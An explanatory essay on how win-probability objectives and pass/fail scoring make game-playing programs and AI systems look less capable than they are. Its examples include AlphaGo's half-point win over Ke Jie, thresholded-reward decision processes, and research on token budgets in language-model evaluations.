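# Win-probability objectives and why they understate what a system can do

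## Playing to win and playing for the margin

A win-probability objective counts only whether an agent succeeds, so every success is worth the same. Many programs that play board games have such an objective, and many tests and training rewards for language models likewise mark an answer only as a pass or a fail. An agent with this objective has no reason to succeed by a wider margin, so its margin is a poor guide to how much better it could have done. People who read the margin as a measure of ability will tend to underrate the agent.

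The standard example comes from the board game Go. On 23 May 2017 in Wuzhen, China, the program AlphaGo, built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, played the first of three games against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world. AlphaGo won by half a point, the smallest margin the rules allow. At the press conference afterwards, VentureBeat reported, DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis explained that AlphaGo tries to maximize its probability of winning rather than its margin, and that at every decision it takes what looks like "the most certain path to victory".

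Ke Jie lost by half a point, but those following the game mostly did not see it as a near miss. *AlphaGo prevails over Ke Jie 9P in first round of 3-game match* (Garlock, 2017) reports that the Go programmer Anders Kierulf thought Ke Jie never seemed to have a real chance, and that the professional commentator Michael Redmond thought AlphaGo was ahead from fairly early on. These are opinions, not measurements, but they fit Hassabis's account that the game was not as close as the score.

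### How a Go game is scored

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Black moves first. A player who completely surrounds a group of enemy stones takes them off the board, and the game ends when both players pass one after the other. Under the Chinese rules, which applied in Wuzhen, a player scores one point for every intersection their stones occupy or enclose.

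Moving first gives Black an advantage usually estimated at five to seven points. To offset it, White receives a fixed number of extra points called komi, which is 7.5 under Chinese rules and 6.5 under Japanese and Korean rules. The half point prevents ties.

Ke Jie, playing Black, finished with 184 intersections. AlphaGo finished with 177, plus 7.5 points of komi, for a total of 184.5. It won by half a point, the smallest margin possible when intersections are whole numbers and komi includes a half point. With one more intersection, Ke Jie would have won 185 to 183.5.

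Changing komi moves the line between winning and losing. With a komi of 6.5 the same final board would have been a half-point win for Ke Jie. It does not follow that he would have won under that rule. A program aiming at the new line would have had a reason to look for one more intersection, and the final count gives no hint of how many more it could have found. (The case is hypothetical in any event, since AlphaGo had trained with a komi of 7.5.)

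Strong players often resign once they judge a game lost, and the score is then never counted. All five of AlphaGo's games against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016 ended in resignation, which is why, as VentureBeat pointed out, that match had not exposed the program's habit of winning by small margins. AlphaGo won all 60 of the fast games it played online around New Year 2017, and the list of results in CWI's *AlphaGo*, a page hosted by a Dutch research institute, shows that 14 of them were counted. It won eight of those 14 by 2.5 points or less and none by more than 7.5. These figures are weak evidence of the habit, because players resign when they are far behind, so the games that reach a count are mostly the ones that looked close to the loser. A program playing for points and one playing only to win could both have small margins in their counted games.

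### Where the points drop out

Better evidence comes from how the program works. AlphaGo combines two neural networks with a search. According to Okun's report from Wuzhen on a talk by David Silver, the project's lead researcher, a policy network suggests good next moves and a value network gives the probability of winning from a given position. The value network is an example of a value function, the part of a program that estimates how good a position is.

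DeepMind trained these networks partly by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system's settings to make actions more likely when they earn a high numerical score, called a reward. AlphaGo's reward came at the end of games it played against itself and depended only on who had won. The value network learned to predict the winner of such games, so its training treated a win by half a point the same as a win by 40 points.

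During a game, the program chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search. Each pass of the search starts from the current position and follows moves that the policy network rates highly or that have done well in earlier passes. When the search reaches a position it has not yet examined, the value network estimates the chance of winning from there, and this estimate is included in the running average for every move on the path. After many passes, the program plays the move that the search has visited most.

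This procedure compares chances of winning and never counts points, so a 20-point lead is better than a two-point lead only if it makes the win more secure. AlphaGo could therefore make slack moves, which give up points without changing who wins, without lowering its estimated chance of winning. CWI records one case from another Wuzhen game, in which AlphaGo conceded more points than its opponents had been trying to win with their last trick.

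### Objective, margin, pass mark and capability

The same structure appears well outside Go. Let *x* be an agent's result on some scale, and let *c* be the pass mark. The margin is *m* = *x* − *c*, which is positive for a success and negative for a failure. An agent with a win-probability objective tries to maximize the probability that *m* is greater than zero, while an agent that plays for the margin tries to maximize the average value of *m*.

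In Ke Jie's game, seen from Black's side, *x* was 7 (184 minus 177), *c* was the komi of 7.5, and *m* was −0.5. On a programming test, *c* might be a set of automatic checks that the code must pass. Those checks may not measure the code's speed or clarity at all.

Capability is harder to define. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, observed that evaluating models' capabilities had become a field of its own before anyone had examined what it means to say that a model can do something. Here, a capability is the best result a system can reach on a task, given both a stated goal and a stated budget of time and computation.

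The question "By how many points could AlphaGo have beaten Ke Jie?" has no answer until someone specifies what the program is playing for. Playing for points means accepting some risk of defeat for the chance of a larger win, so the way of playing with the highest average margin will generally not have the highest winning rate. AlphaGo's ability to win and its ability to collect points are therefore different quantities, and the match gives direct evidence only about winning. *AlphaGo's next move* (Hassabis and Silver, 2017) announced that the summit in Wuzhen was the program's last match event, so no later match provided direct evidence about points.

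The computation budget matters because nearly any search does better with a larger one. Even a result reported simply as "AlphaGo beat Ke Jie" was achieved with a particular budget. The version that played in Wuzhen ran on a single machine and, according to Okun, used a tenth of the computation used by the version that played Lee Sedol.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how language models' scores change with their budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The researchers, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks and let each attempt continue far past the usual limit. On FrontierMath, which contains expert-level mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points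 to scores on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert questions from many subjects, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

The FrontierMath figure is rough because it rests on 12 problems, and the reported spread of ±11.0 points is nearly as large as the gain. The models may not have reached their limit on SWE-Bench Pro, despite the small gain there, since McFadyen and colleagues tested only a few simple ways of using the extra tokens and warn that others might do better. They advise reporting capability as a curve over a range of token budgets. Their results support this, because a single score at a single limit would have missed a good deal of capability on two of these benchmarks, though almost none on the third.

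*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the crudest version of the problem, in which a model appears unable to solve a task because the generation limit cuts off its response before the answer. It recommends reporting the generation budget and the scoring rule with a benchmark result before anyone interprets that result as capability.

### Two separate losses of information

Information about capability can be lost through the agent or the evaluator. An agent with a win-probability objective has no reason to do better than succeed, so it may never produce a better result. The evaluator may record only "pass" or "fail", which discards any margin. Such coarse records are common. Four of the five benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues ran in their main experiment score each answer as 1 or 0.

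It is easy to run the two together, because they often occur together and both make a system look weaker than it is. An invented example separates them. A company asks a coding agent to speed up a slow database query, and the test passes any version that finishes in under 100 milliseconds. Within its budget, the agent could get the query down to 20 milliseconds. The company can choose what to reward and what to log:

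| What the agent's reward depends on | Log keeps only pass or fail | Log keeps the running time |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the test | pass | 90 ms |
| Speed | pass | 20 ms |

If the company starts at the top left and improves only its log, it learns that the query took exactly 90 milliseconds, which is 70 milliseconds slower than the agent could have made it. If it changes only the reward, the query runs in 20 milliseconds, but the log entry is still "pass", as it would be for an agent whose best was 99. The company learns the agent's capability only by making both changes, and then only for the one budget it tried.

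The 90 in the table is illustrative. An agent rewarded only for passing might have stopped at 60, or might have hit 20 because the fastest solution happened to be the easiest to write. Indifference to the margin removes the reason to go further, but results are pushed towards the pass mark only when something else favors a smaller margin, as when the safer move in Go also gives up points.

In Ke Jie's first game against AlphaGo, the score was known to the half point but still didn't show what the program could do, almost entirely because the program was indifferent to its margin of victory. The games against Lee Sedol revealed even less, because the program was again playing only to win and the games ended by resignation, which left no score to record.

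The two losses also differ in how far an evaluator can repair them afterwards. If the evaluator has kept the full output of a test, they can grade it more finely later, perhaps years later. But regrading can't recover a solution that the agent never looked for, and finding one requires a new run with a different goal or a harder pass mark.

### A lower bound that looks like a measurement

A system's result shows that it can do at least that well under the same conditions, which sets a lower bound on its capability but not an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argued that this is true of AI evaluations in general. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) had warned that models sometimes have capabilities that researchers are unaware of, and had listed too much trust in evaluations among the hazards.

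A reader who does not know an agent's objective will naturally take "won by half a point" or "ran in 90 milliseconds" as a measurement of what the agent can do, when it is only a lower bound. This mistake is serious in safety work, where the question is usually how much a system could do if someone pushed it.

An agent with a win-probability objective has every reason to pass a test, so indifference to the margin cannot explain a failure, but a tight budget can. The gains on FrontierMath, for example, came from attempts that would have counted as failures at the usual limit. Indifference hides only ability beyond what is needed to pass, so a test that a system sometimes fails is more informative about its limits than one it always passes.

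One way to learn more about a system that always wins is to make winning harder. DeepMind had done this with AlphaGo using handicap stones, extra stones that the weaker side places on the board before play begins. In the talk Okun reported, Silver said the version then playing Ke Jie was three stones stronger than the one that had beaten Lee Sedol four games to one, a gap nobody could have guessed from a half-point win.

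But Silver cautioned that handicaps between programs may not convert directly into handicaps between people, and professional players at the summit suggested a reason. The program that receives the stones starts ahead, and AlphaGo plays slack moves when it is ahead, so it may give its opponent chances to catch up that a human with the same lead would not. If they were right, the three-stone handicap exaggerated the gap between the two versions because the weaker one was also playing only to win.

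## How an agent that maximizes its chance of winning decides

A slack move can come from a correct calculation, even though it looks like a mistake to anyone counting points. Suppose an agent must choose between plans, each with an uncertain final margin, *M*. An agent that plays for the margin picks the plan with the highest average margin, E[*M*], while one with a win-probability objective picks the plan with the highest chance of winning, P(*M* > 0). These can be different plans because the size of a win or loss affects the average margin but not the chance of winning.

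The normal distribution, or bell curve, makes the difference easy to calculate. It has a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely results spread around the mean (about two thirds of them fall within one σ of it). If *M* follows this distribution, then

P(*M* > 0) = Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a result falls below a point *z* standard deviations above the mean. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(3) is 99.9%. Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, derived the same formula for sports, where the final score is the sum of many separate plays. When many plays remain, the strategy most likely to win is the one with the highest ratio of average margin to spread.

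Suppose the agent can choose between two plans. The ambitious plan has an average margin of +10 points and a spread of 10, so it wins Φ(1), or 84%, of the time. The cautious plan has an average margin of +3 and a spread of 1, so it wins Φ(3), or 99.9%, of the time. An agent that maximizes its margin chooses the ambitious plan, while an agent with a win-probability objective chooses the cautious one and gives up seven points on average. It would choose the cautious plan even if that plan's average margin were only slightly above 1, because the plan would still win more often than the ambitious one.

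Go has no dice or hidden cards, so the spread comes from what the program cannot read ahead. The bell curve is also an approximation. It implies that a player with a positive average margin always has a better than even chance of winning, but *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) describes positions where this fails. A player may be likely to lose by a little but have a small chance of capturing a large group of stones. If the player loses by one point 70% of the time and wins by 20 points otherwise, the average margin is +5.3, but the chance of winning is only 30%.

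### Why extra points lose their value

Φ is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. The table shows how much one more point raises an agent's chance of winning when the spread is 2.

| Average margin | Chance of winning | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 19.1 percentage points |
| +2 | 84.1% | 9.2 percentage points |
| +4 | 97.7% | 1.7 percentage points |
| +6 | 99.9% | 0.1 percentage points |

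A point is worth about 170 times as much to the agent when the game is level as when it leads by six. (The Go program in *SAI* (2019) uses a similar S-shaped curve for its winning chances.) An agent that is well ahead can still collect points, but they add so little to its objective that almost any other consideration can outweigh them.

The spread usually shrinks as a game goes on, because less can still change the result. This makes the curve steeper near zero and flatter elsewhere. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen give the example of a Go move that loses one point, which might reduce the chance of winning by 5% early in the game and by 50% near the end. In a level game, the formula gives a 5% drop for a one-point loss when the spread is about eight points.

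They also describe how this looks in a game with a large handicap. Black's lead can shrink steadily while Black's estimated chance of winning stays above 90%, until the expected score turns negative and that chance collapses. Someone watching only the winning chances would look for a blunder at that moment, although the last mistake may have been no larger than the ones before it.

### Planning with the score in view

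Most agents make many decisions and can switch between ambitious and cautious plans as the score changes. *Thresholded Rewards* (McMillen and Veloso, 2007) shows how to do so optimally. It starts from a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, the action leads to a new state with known probabilities, and the agent collects rewards along the way. The agent usually aims to maximize its expected total reward.

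In a thresholded-rewards decision process, the rewards along the way add up to a score. When time runs out, a threshold function converts that score into the reward that counts. For a game, this final reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, so its average equals the probability of winning minus the probability of losing.

The usual way of solving such problems assumes that the best action depends only on the current state. That is no longer true if the state describes only the position on the field, because a team with the ball at midfield should play differently when it is a goal up and when it is a goal down. McMillen and Veloso fix this as follows:

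1. They expand the state to include the position, the time left and the score so far.
2. They set the reward to zero in every state except those where time has run out. There, the reward is the threshold function applied to the score.
3. They calculate backward from the end. For each state with one step left, they work out the average final reward under each action and keep the best action. They then use those values for the states with two steps left, and so on back to the start.

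Each state needs only one calculation, because time only moves forward. But the problem is larger, since the number of expanded states grows with the square of the game's length. A game with three basic states and 120 steps has about 43,200 expanded states.

*Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (Xia and Pan, 2025) later took the same approach. It minimizes the probability that a total reward falls short of a target, and it adds the amount the agent still needs to the state. It uses this to solve the related problem of finding the highest target that an agent can beat with a given reliability. The method finds the best policy for one target, raises the target to what that policy achieves, and repeats until no policy does better. The best policy for one target can be far from best for a higher one, which is a formal reason to test a system against a moving pass mark.

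### Robot soccer with three plays

McMillen and Veloso illustrate their method with a simplified robot soccer game. At each step the team chooses one of three plays, and the opponent never changes its behavior.

| Play | Team scores | Opponent scores | No goal | Average change in goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0 |
| Offensive | 25% | 50% | 25% | −0.25 |
| Defensive | 1% | 2% | 97% | −0.01 |

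A team that maximizes its average goal difference always chooses the balanced play. In a 120-step game, it wins 44.2% of the time, loses 44.2% and ties 11.6%.

A team that maximizes its final reward does something else. The backward calculation for the last step gives these values for the probability of winning minus the probability of losing:

| Score with one step left | Balanced | Offensive | Defensive | Best play |
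|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ahead | 1 | 1 | 1 | any |
| One ahead | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.98 | defensive |
| Level | 0 | −0.25 | −0.01 | balanced |
| One behind | −0.95 | −0.75 | −0.99 | offensive |
| Two behind | −1 | −1 | −1 | any |

With two steps left and the score level, the balanced play is again best. It produces a one-goal lead (worth 0.98) 5% of the time and a one-goal deficit (worth −0.75) 5% of the time. Otherwise the score stays level (worth 0). The expected value is 0.05 × 0.98 − 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0115, so the team wins slightly more often than it loses. But its average goal difference over the two steps is 0.05 × (−0.01) + 0.05 × (−0.25) = −0.013, so it concedes slightly more goals than it scores.

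The same thing happens over the full 120 steps. McMillen and Veloso found that the optimal policy wins about 50% of the time, loses 35% and ties 15%. It plays defensively with a large enough lead and offensively with a large enough deficit, and it needs a smaller lead or deficit to switch as time runs out. No play has a positive average goal difference, so no policy can have one either. For the optimal policy, the average over a game is

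−0.01 × (average number of defensive steps) − 0.25 × (average number of offensive steps)

which is below zero because the policy sometimes uses both plays. Always playing balanced gives an average of exactly zero. Anyone who ranked the two teams by goal difference would therefore put the team with the better record second, even though both teams have the same three plays available and face the same opponent.

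McMillen and Veloso also generated 5,000 random games in which the opponent was more likely to score than the team, whichever play the team chose. Teams that maximized goal difference lost more often than they won, with an average final reward of −0.066. Teams that maximized the final reward won more often than they lost, with an average of +0.197, even though their expected goal difference was negative in every game. The size of this advantage depends on the opponent's fixed behavior, and an opponent that also adjusted to the score would presumably reduce it.

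### Three sources of a small margin

A leading agent can end up with a small margin because it gave up points to make a win more likely, because its moves gave the same chance of winning, or because it could not detect which move was better. The final score may not show which of these happened.

An agent gives up points for safety when the move that wins more often has a lower average margin. The cautious plan with the average of +3 does this, and so does a soccer team that defends a one-goal lead. McMillen (2009), in *Thresholded-Rewards Decision Problems*, measured the loss with real AIBO robots, three on each side. In 12 ten-minute games with its usual play, the team scored 35 goals and conceded 42 against opponents using the same play. In another 12 games, all three robots defended, and the team scored no goals and conceded 22. The average goal difference fell from −0.6 to −1.8 per game.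 Even so, the policy that McMillen calculated from these results switches to all-out defense as soon as the team takes the lead, however much time is left. The data were limited, and McMillen could not test the policy extensively on the robots, three of which broke during the experiments.

Human teams can make the same trade. In one of Skinner's basketball examples, a leading team deliberately fouls an opponent, which gives the opponent two free throws instead of a normal two-point shot. The opponent makes 50% of its normal shots and 55% of its free throws, so each foul raises its average from 1.0 to 1.1 points. Fouling still improves the leader's chance of winning when the lead is large enough and little enough time remains, because the points from two free throws vary less than the points from one two-point shot.

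The agent is truly indifferent when no move can change the result. A soccer team that leads by two with one step left will win whatever it does, so all three plays have a value of exactly 1. McMillen calls these the "don't care" regions of the policy. The choice there depends on a tie-breaking rule, which may be as arbitrary as the order in which a program lists its options. McMillen and Veloso's team chose the balanced play by default, which loses no goals on average. If its default had been the offensive play, it would have given up a quarter of a goal per step in these positions without losing any more games.

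Chess has no points margin, but its programs have a similar problem when many moves win. The Leela Chess Zero project announced a new part of its neural network that predicts how many moves remain (Lc0, 2020). One intended use was to make the program win in fewer moves and spend less time "shuffling", or moving pieces without making progress.

The third source is noise in the agent's estimates. Suppose an agent compares two moves by simulating the rest of the game many times after each, and one move is worth a point more. If the spread is 2 and the game is level, the agent needs about 50 simulations per move before the difference in winning chances is twice the typical random error. If it is six points ahead, it needs about 5,000. With fewer simulations, it will often choose the worse move, even though a more accurate calculation would have shown which was better.

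Go programs have this problem. Baudiš (2011) attributed the poor moves of programs using Monte Carlo tree search, in positions with an extreme advantage or disadvantage, to a low signal-to-noise ratio. *SAI* likewise observes that the best moves cannot be told apart from worse ones by the chance of winning when it is very high or very low. A neural network's estimates can also contain errors that more simulations do not average out. The problem should partly limit itself, though, because each point affects the chance of winning more as the lead shrinks, and the agent can again detect what a lost point does to that chance. A program can therefore let a large lead shrink to a small one and then defend it accurately.

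It is often hard to tell from a game record which of these happened. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen report that most Go engines start playing moves that lose points once their estimated chance of winning reaches roughly 98%. They analyzed an online game in which White was probably getting moves from an engine. White played almost perfectly until move 86, when White's chance of winning reached 98%. After that, White gave up points, but the chance of winning did not change. A game is not quite decided at 98%, so true indifference is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

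Changing the agent gives clearer evidence. A tie-breaking rule that favors points removes the effect of true indifference without making the agent win less often, and more computation reduces the noise. The agent will still give up points for safety unless someone changes its objective.

McMillen did change the objective, in a simulated game of Capture the Flag with five players on each side. Under the new reward a one-point win was worth 10, a loss cost 10, and each further point in a winning margin added 1. These figures compare the best policies under the two rewards, as calculated from a model of the game:

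| Opponent | Average winning margin, old reward | Average winning margin, new reward | Wins minus losses, old reward | Wins minus losses, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attackers | 2.01 | 2.29 | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Two attackers | 1.34 | 1.35 | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Four attackers | 2.42 | 3.13 | 62.9% | 61.6% |

Against the opponent with no attackers, the larger margin did not reduce the agent's chance of winning, to the precision of the calculation. Against the one with four attackers, it reduced that chance slightly, so giving up some of those points had made a win safer. The opponent with two attackers was much harder to beat, and the new reward changed almost nothing. McMillen also tried a reward that valued a win by *n* points *n* times as much as a win by one. This raised the average winning margin against that opponent to 1.76, but wins minus losses fell to 2.2%. How much an agent's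 margin understates what it could have scored therefore depends on the opponent as well as on the agent. In these results, the agent could score extra points with the least reduction in its chance of winning when the opponent was easy to beat.

### Taking risks when behind

An agent that expects to lose prefers more risk. When μ is negative, a wider spread raises Φ(μ/σ), because it makes a recovery more likely. Suppose one plan has an average margin of −3 and a spread of 1, and another has an average of −10 and a spread of 10. The first wins 0.1% of the time and the second wins 16%. The agent chooses the second and gives up seven points on average, as it did when it was ahead.

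The soccer team does this when it trails by one with one step left. The offensive play gives up a quarter of a goal on average but cuts the chance of losing from 95% to 75%. Skinner analyzes a similar choice for a basketball team that makes 50% of its two-point shots and 30% of its three-point shots, against a slightly better opponent. Shooting only threes lowers the team's expected score by 10% but raises the variance (the square of the spread) by 90%. Under Skinner's rule, the team should switch to threes when it trails by more than about 0.39 points per remaining possession. If it trails by 10 with 20 possessions left, switching raises its chance of winning from about 2.9% to 3.3% but increases its expected final deficit from 12 points to 14.

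Gambling provides a more extreme case. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, analyzes a gambler who makes even-money bets until reaching a target or going broke. If the gambler wins each bet with probability *p* and loses it with probability *q*, then betting one unit at a time turns *x* units into a target of *a* units with probability

((*q*/*p*)^*x* − 1) / ((*q*/*p*)^*a* − 1)

On an American roulette wheel, a bet on red wins with probability 18/38. A gambler who tries to turn 50 units into 100 with one-unit bets succeeds about 0.5% of the time, because the casino's advantage accumulates over hundreds of bets. Betting all 50 units at once succeeds 47% of the time. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage, whose book Siegrist's article follows, proved that no other strategy does better at unfavorable odds. A gambler who cared only about average wealth would not bet, because betting all 50 units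 at once loses 2.6 units on average.

Margins can therefore understate an agent's ability in both wins and losses. An agent that wins by 3 may have been able to win by 10 on average, and one that loses by an average of 10 may have been able to keep the loss to 3. A heavy defeat still counts as a loss, but its size may reflect the risks the agent took for a small chance of winning rather than a gap in ability.

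### Whether winning is the right goal

Maximizing the chance of winning is the correct goal in most contests, because a bigger win usually earns no bigger prize. An agent that accepted 16 losses in 100 games in order to win the rest by more would be playing badly. One exception is the qualifying round of a tournament, where McMillen notes that a large win may be worth something too, so a different reward is appropriate.

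The better an agent maximizes its chance of winning, the less its margin has to do with how many points it could have collected. The two can still be related, because building a lead is often the safest way to win, especially early in a game, but the connection can also disappear completely. Suppose one agent can carry out both an ambitious plan and a cautious plan, while another is skilled enough only for the cautious one. If the cautious plan is more likely to win, both agents choose it. They both win 99.9% of their games, by three points on average, and an observer could watch thousands of these games without finding any difference between them. The first agent could have averaged 10 points with the ambitious plan, but the observer would see this only if the agent sometimes chose the plan that was less likely to win.

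## Why Go programs are trained on wins and losses

Early Go programs mostly looked some moves ahead, estimated how many points of territory each side would finish with, and chose the move with the best estimated score. Chen (2004), in *Maximizing the chance of winning in searching Go game trees*, argued that score was the wrong quantity to maximize in tournament play.

Chen's example is a tournament game that Chen's own program, Go Intellect, lost as Black. It was leading by about 20 points but had one large group of stones that White could still attack. One more move there would have made the group safe and practically settled the game. Go Intellect instead played where it seemed to gain more territory, and White killed the group.

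A program that maximizes expected territory can make this mistake even when it sees the danger, because enough extra points will outweigh a small risk of defeat. Chen therefore wrote a formula that turned an estimated score into a chance of winning. For a 20-point lead after 130 moves, with a typical amount of unsettled border, the formula gave a 75% chance. Chen noted that a human expert with that lead would be almost sure of winning, but Go Intellect did not play at that level. In tests, the new version did fine when no large group was in danger, but it played slightly worse than the old one when there was a fight on the board, because it could not judge how likely each group was to survive.

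Two compromises did help. One made Go Intellect attack less when it was ahead and more when it was behind. The other kept the territory estimate but added 10 points when the chance of winning exceeded 99% and subtracted 10 when it fell below 1%. In 2004, the chance of winning was the better goal in principle, but programs could not yet estimate it reliably.

### What the Monte Carlo programmers measured

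Monte Carlo programs made it much easier to evaluate a position. They play many partly random games from the position to the end and average the results. Programmers don't have to write a rule to predict whether a group will live, because in each game it either lives or dies. Each game ends with a score, so a programmer can average either the scores or the wins.

Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* describes the first version of Crazy Stone, which averaged the scores of its simulated games and still won an online tournament against eight other programs. By the time of Coulom's *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* (2007), the program chose moves by their winning rate. The rival program MoGo also used 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*, Wang and Gelly called this "much more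 robust" than using territory, but they gave no figure for the difference.

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search (MCTS) for Computer Go*, an undated set of lecture slides by Bouzy, reports that a version of his program that averaged wins beat one that averaged scores 65% to 35%. Doubling the number of simulations gave only 60% to 40%, so in these results changing the target helped at least as much as doubling the computing time. Bouzy typically tested such changes over a few hundred games, which leaves an uncertainty of about five percentage points either way. The two improvements therefore can't be ranked with confidence, but the advantage of averaging wins is not in doubt.

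Bouzy also tried a mixture, in which a simulated game counted for its score plus a bonus of 45 points if it was a win. The mixture beat the pure score by the same 65% to 35%. Counting wins may have worked because it reduces noise. Random games can end with huge captures, and a few of these can dominate an average of scores but not an average of wins. It may also have worked because scores reward the margin of victory rather than victory itself. The mixture still included the score, yet it did as well against the pure score as wins alone did, which suggests that what mattered was a large step in value between losing and winning. This evidence doesn't fully separate the two explanations, since a 45-point bonus also reduces the effect of noise.

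In *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go*, Gelly and Silver (2011) found it surprising that training on wins and losses had been more successful than training on the final score, since the score is more informative and also shows who won. They attributed this to the win/loss reward encouraging risky moves when behind and calm ones when ahead, as expert players do. A program that maximizes its expected score cannot play this way. They noted that many researchers had nevertheless trained programs on the final score.

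### AlphaGo's value network

Silver later led the AlphaGo project, which kept the win/loss reward. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a policy network to predict human players' moves. They then improved it by reinforcement learning, and the improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original.

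The improved network then played itself to produce training data for the value network. Silver and colleagues took 30 million positions, each from a different game, and trained the value network to predict who had won. They used only one position per game because the network had memorized results when they first trained it on many positions from each human game. In that first attempt, its average squared error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. With one position per game, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

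The final scores of those 30 million games were available without extra work, but DeepMind did not train on them. During play, the search gave equal weight to the value network's estimate and to the winner of a quick simulated game. A much weaker network played these quick games. It picked the human expert's move 24% of the time, against 57% for the full policy network. So AlphaGo's winning chances were estimates of how often one side would win a game between imperfect players, some of them very imperfect.

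### A program trained on the score

Programmers widely believed that training the same kind of program on the score did not work. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, found no published evidence for this and ran the experiment. The score is not obviously a bad target. Pursuing points conflicts with pursuing wins only for players who can make mistakes, because under perfect play, the moves that guarantee the most points also win whenever a win is possible.

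Pasqualini and colleagues started from Leela Zero, an open-source version of AlphaGo Zero, a later AlphaGo that learned without human games. They moved to a 9×9 board, which by their scaling estimate made self-play roughly 800 times faster, and replaced the win/loss target with the final difference in score, from −81 to 81. They also removed the rules for resigning and for ending a won game early, since the program now had a reason to keep playing for points. Training went in cycles:

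1. The current best network played 2,000 games against itself.
2. A new network trained on positions from recent cycles, learning to predict the score.
3. The new network played 400 games against the current best and replaced it if it won at least 55% of them.

Pasqualini and colleagues trained for score, but the third step selected networks by wins rather than points. They decided in advance to stop after 40 cycles, or 80,000 games, without a new best network. The run reached that point after 1.4 million self-play games. They had enlarged the network four times by then, but the last enlargement, at about 900,000 games, brought no relevant improvement.

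They then played the best network against four from SAI, a related project that had trained its networks on wins and losses. Each of the four had an Elo rating, which measures playing strength. The difference between two players' ratings gives the share of games each is expected to win. The last column below shows the share that the Elo formula predicts for a player who scores 48% against the network rated 3000.

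| Approximate rating of the win/loss network | Games won by Leela Zero Score | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| 2500 | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| 3000 | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| 3500 | 15.5% | 4.9% |

In a larger comparison, with 14 networks from the score-trained run and 32 from SAI, the score-trained program stayed about 1,500 Elo points behind SAI after a similar amount of self-play. Using the Elo formula, Pasqualini and colleagues calculate that its strongest network would win fewer than one in 5,000 games against SAI's strongest. The win/loss networks were clearly stronger, but the exact odds are uncertain because, in the table, Leela Zero Score won about three times as often against the 3500 network as the formula predicts. In an earlier trial, however, it lost every game to another network with that rating.

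The program also played 15 games against Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and a co-author of the study, and lost 14 of them. Its only win came in one of the five games in which it searched 20,000 positions per move instead of 400. It had a clear advantage in several of the games it lost. Its play was direct and aggressive, and did not seem to account for either side sacrificing a few stones for a better result. Several times, in a level position, it played for a larger margin when it could have settled for a narrow win, and lost the game as a result.

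One would expect an agent that plays for the margin to overreach somewhat. But these attacks failed so badly that they probably lost points as well. An accurate score maximizer would have avoided them too, so the program must also have misjudged the positions.

Part of the reason may be how much the training target changes between a narrow loss and a narrow win. Going from a half-point loss to a half-point win changes the score by one point, which is 0.6% of the range from −81 to 81, while a win/loss target changes by its whole range. A small error in the predicted score is therefore enough to hide the difference between winning and losing a close game, and Leela Zero Score made its characteristic mistakes in close games.

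Pasqualini and colleagues' single training run produced a competent player, so training on the score can work. The run does not prove that training on the score must produce a weaker player. They took most of their setup from programs that learn from wins and losses, and they chose by judgment when to enlarge the network and slow its learning, so other settings might have suited a score target better. A single run also cannot show how much results vary between runs, although 1,500 points is a lot to attribute to luck. The study covers only the 9×9 board, where a fight can involve most of the stones and there is less room to trade a loss in one area for a gain in another.

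### The price when ahead and when behind

Programmers knew early on how a win/loss target affects a program's style. A 2007 slide by Coulom, showing a game by Crazy Stone, is titled "Win by 0.5, Lose by a lot".

AlphaGo's games contain many examples of a winning program giving up points. Pasqualini and colleagues point to moves 210 and 214 of a game in a book by the professional player Antti Törmänen. In *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, a long discussion on a Go forum, Spight cites move 264 of the fifth game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo took one point there when a play worth 1.25 points was available, and Michael Redmond called the move "small" in his commentary. AlphaGo still won, and according to Spight it may not have lost even one point on the final score. Redmond also reviewed games that AlphaGo played against itself, and often found that the winning side let its lead shrink from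 1.5 or 2.5 points to half a point over the last 20 moves or so.

Professionals also give up points for safety when they are ahead, but Spight thinks many of the programs' moves look silly rather than safe.

AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol, the only one it lost in that match, shows how it played when it was behind. AlphaGo had estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that Lee would play his move 78, and it answered the move badly. After its estimated chance of winning fell, it played a series of moves that only lost points, and it later resigned.

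Taking risks made sense at that point, but several of AlphaGo's moves could work only if Lee missed an obvious reply, which was unlikely for a player of his strength. Coulom's slides show Crazy Stone making similar attacks that depend on a blunder. The quick simulated games probably explain these moves. If the weak network that plays them misses the right reply one time in ten, an empty threat appears to have a 10% chance of working. AlphaGo would then have been maximizing its chance of beating a much weaker player than Lee.

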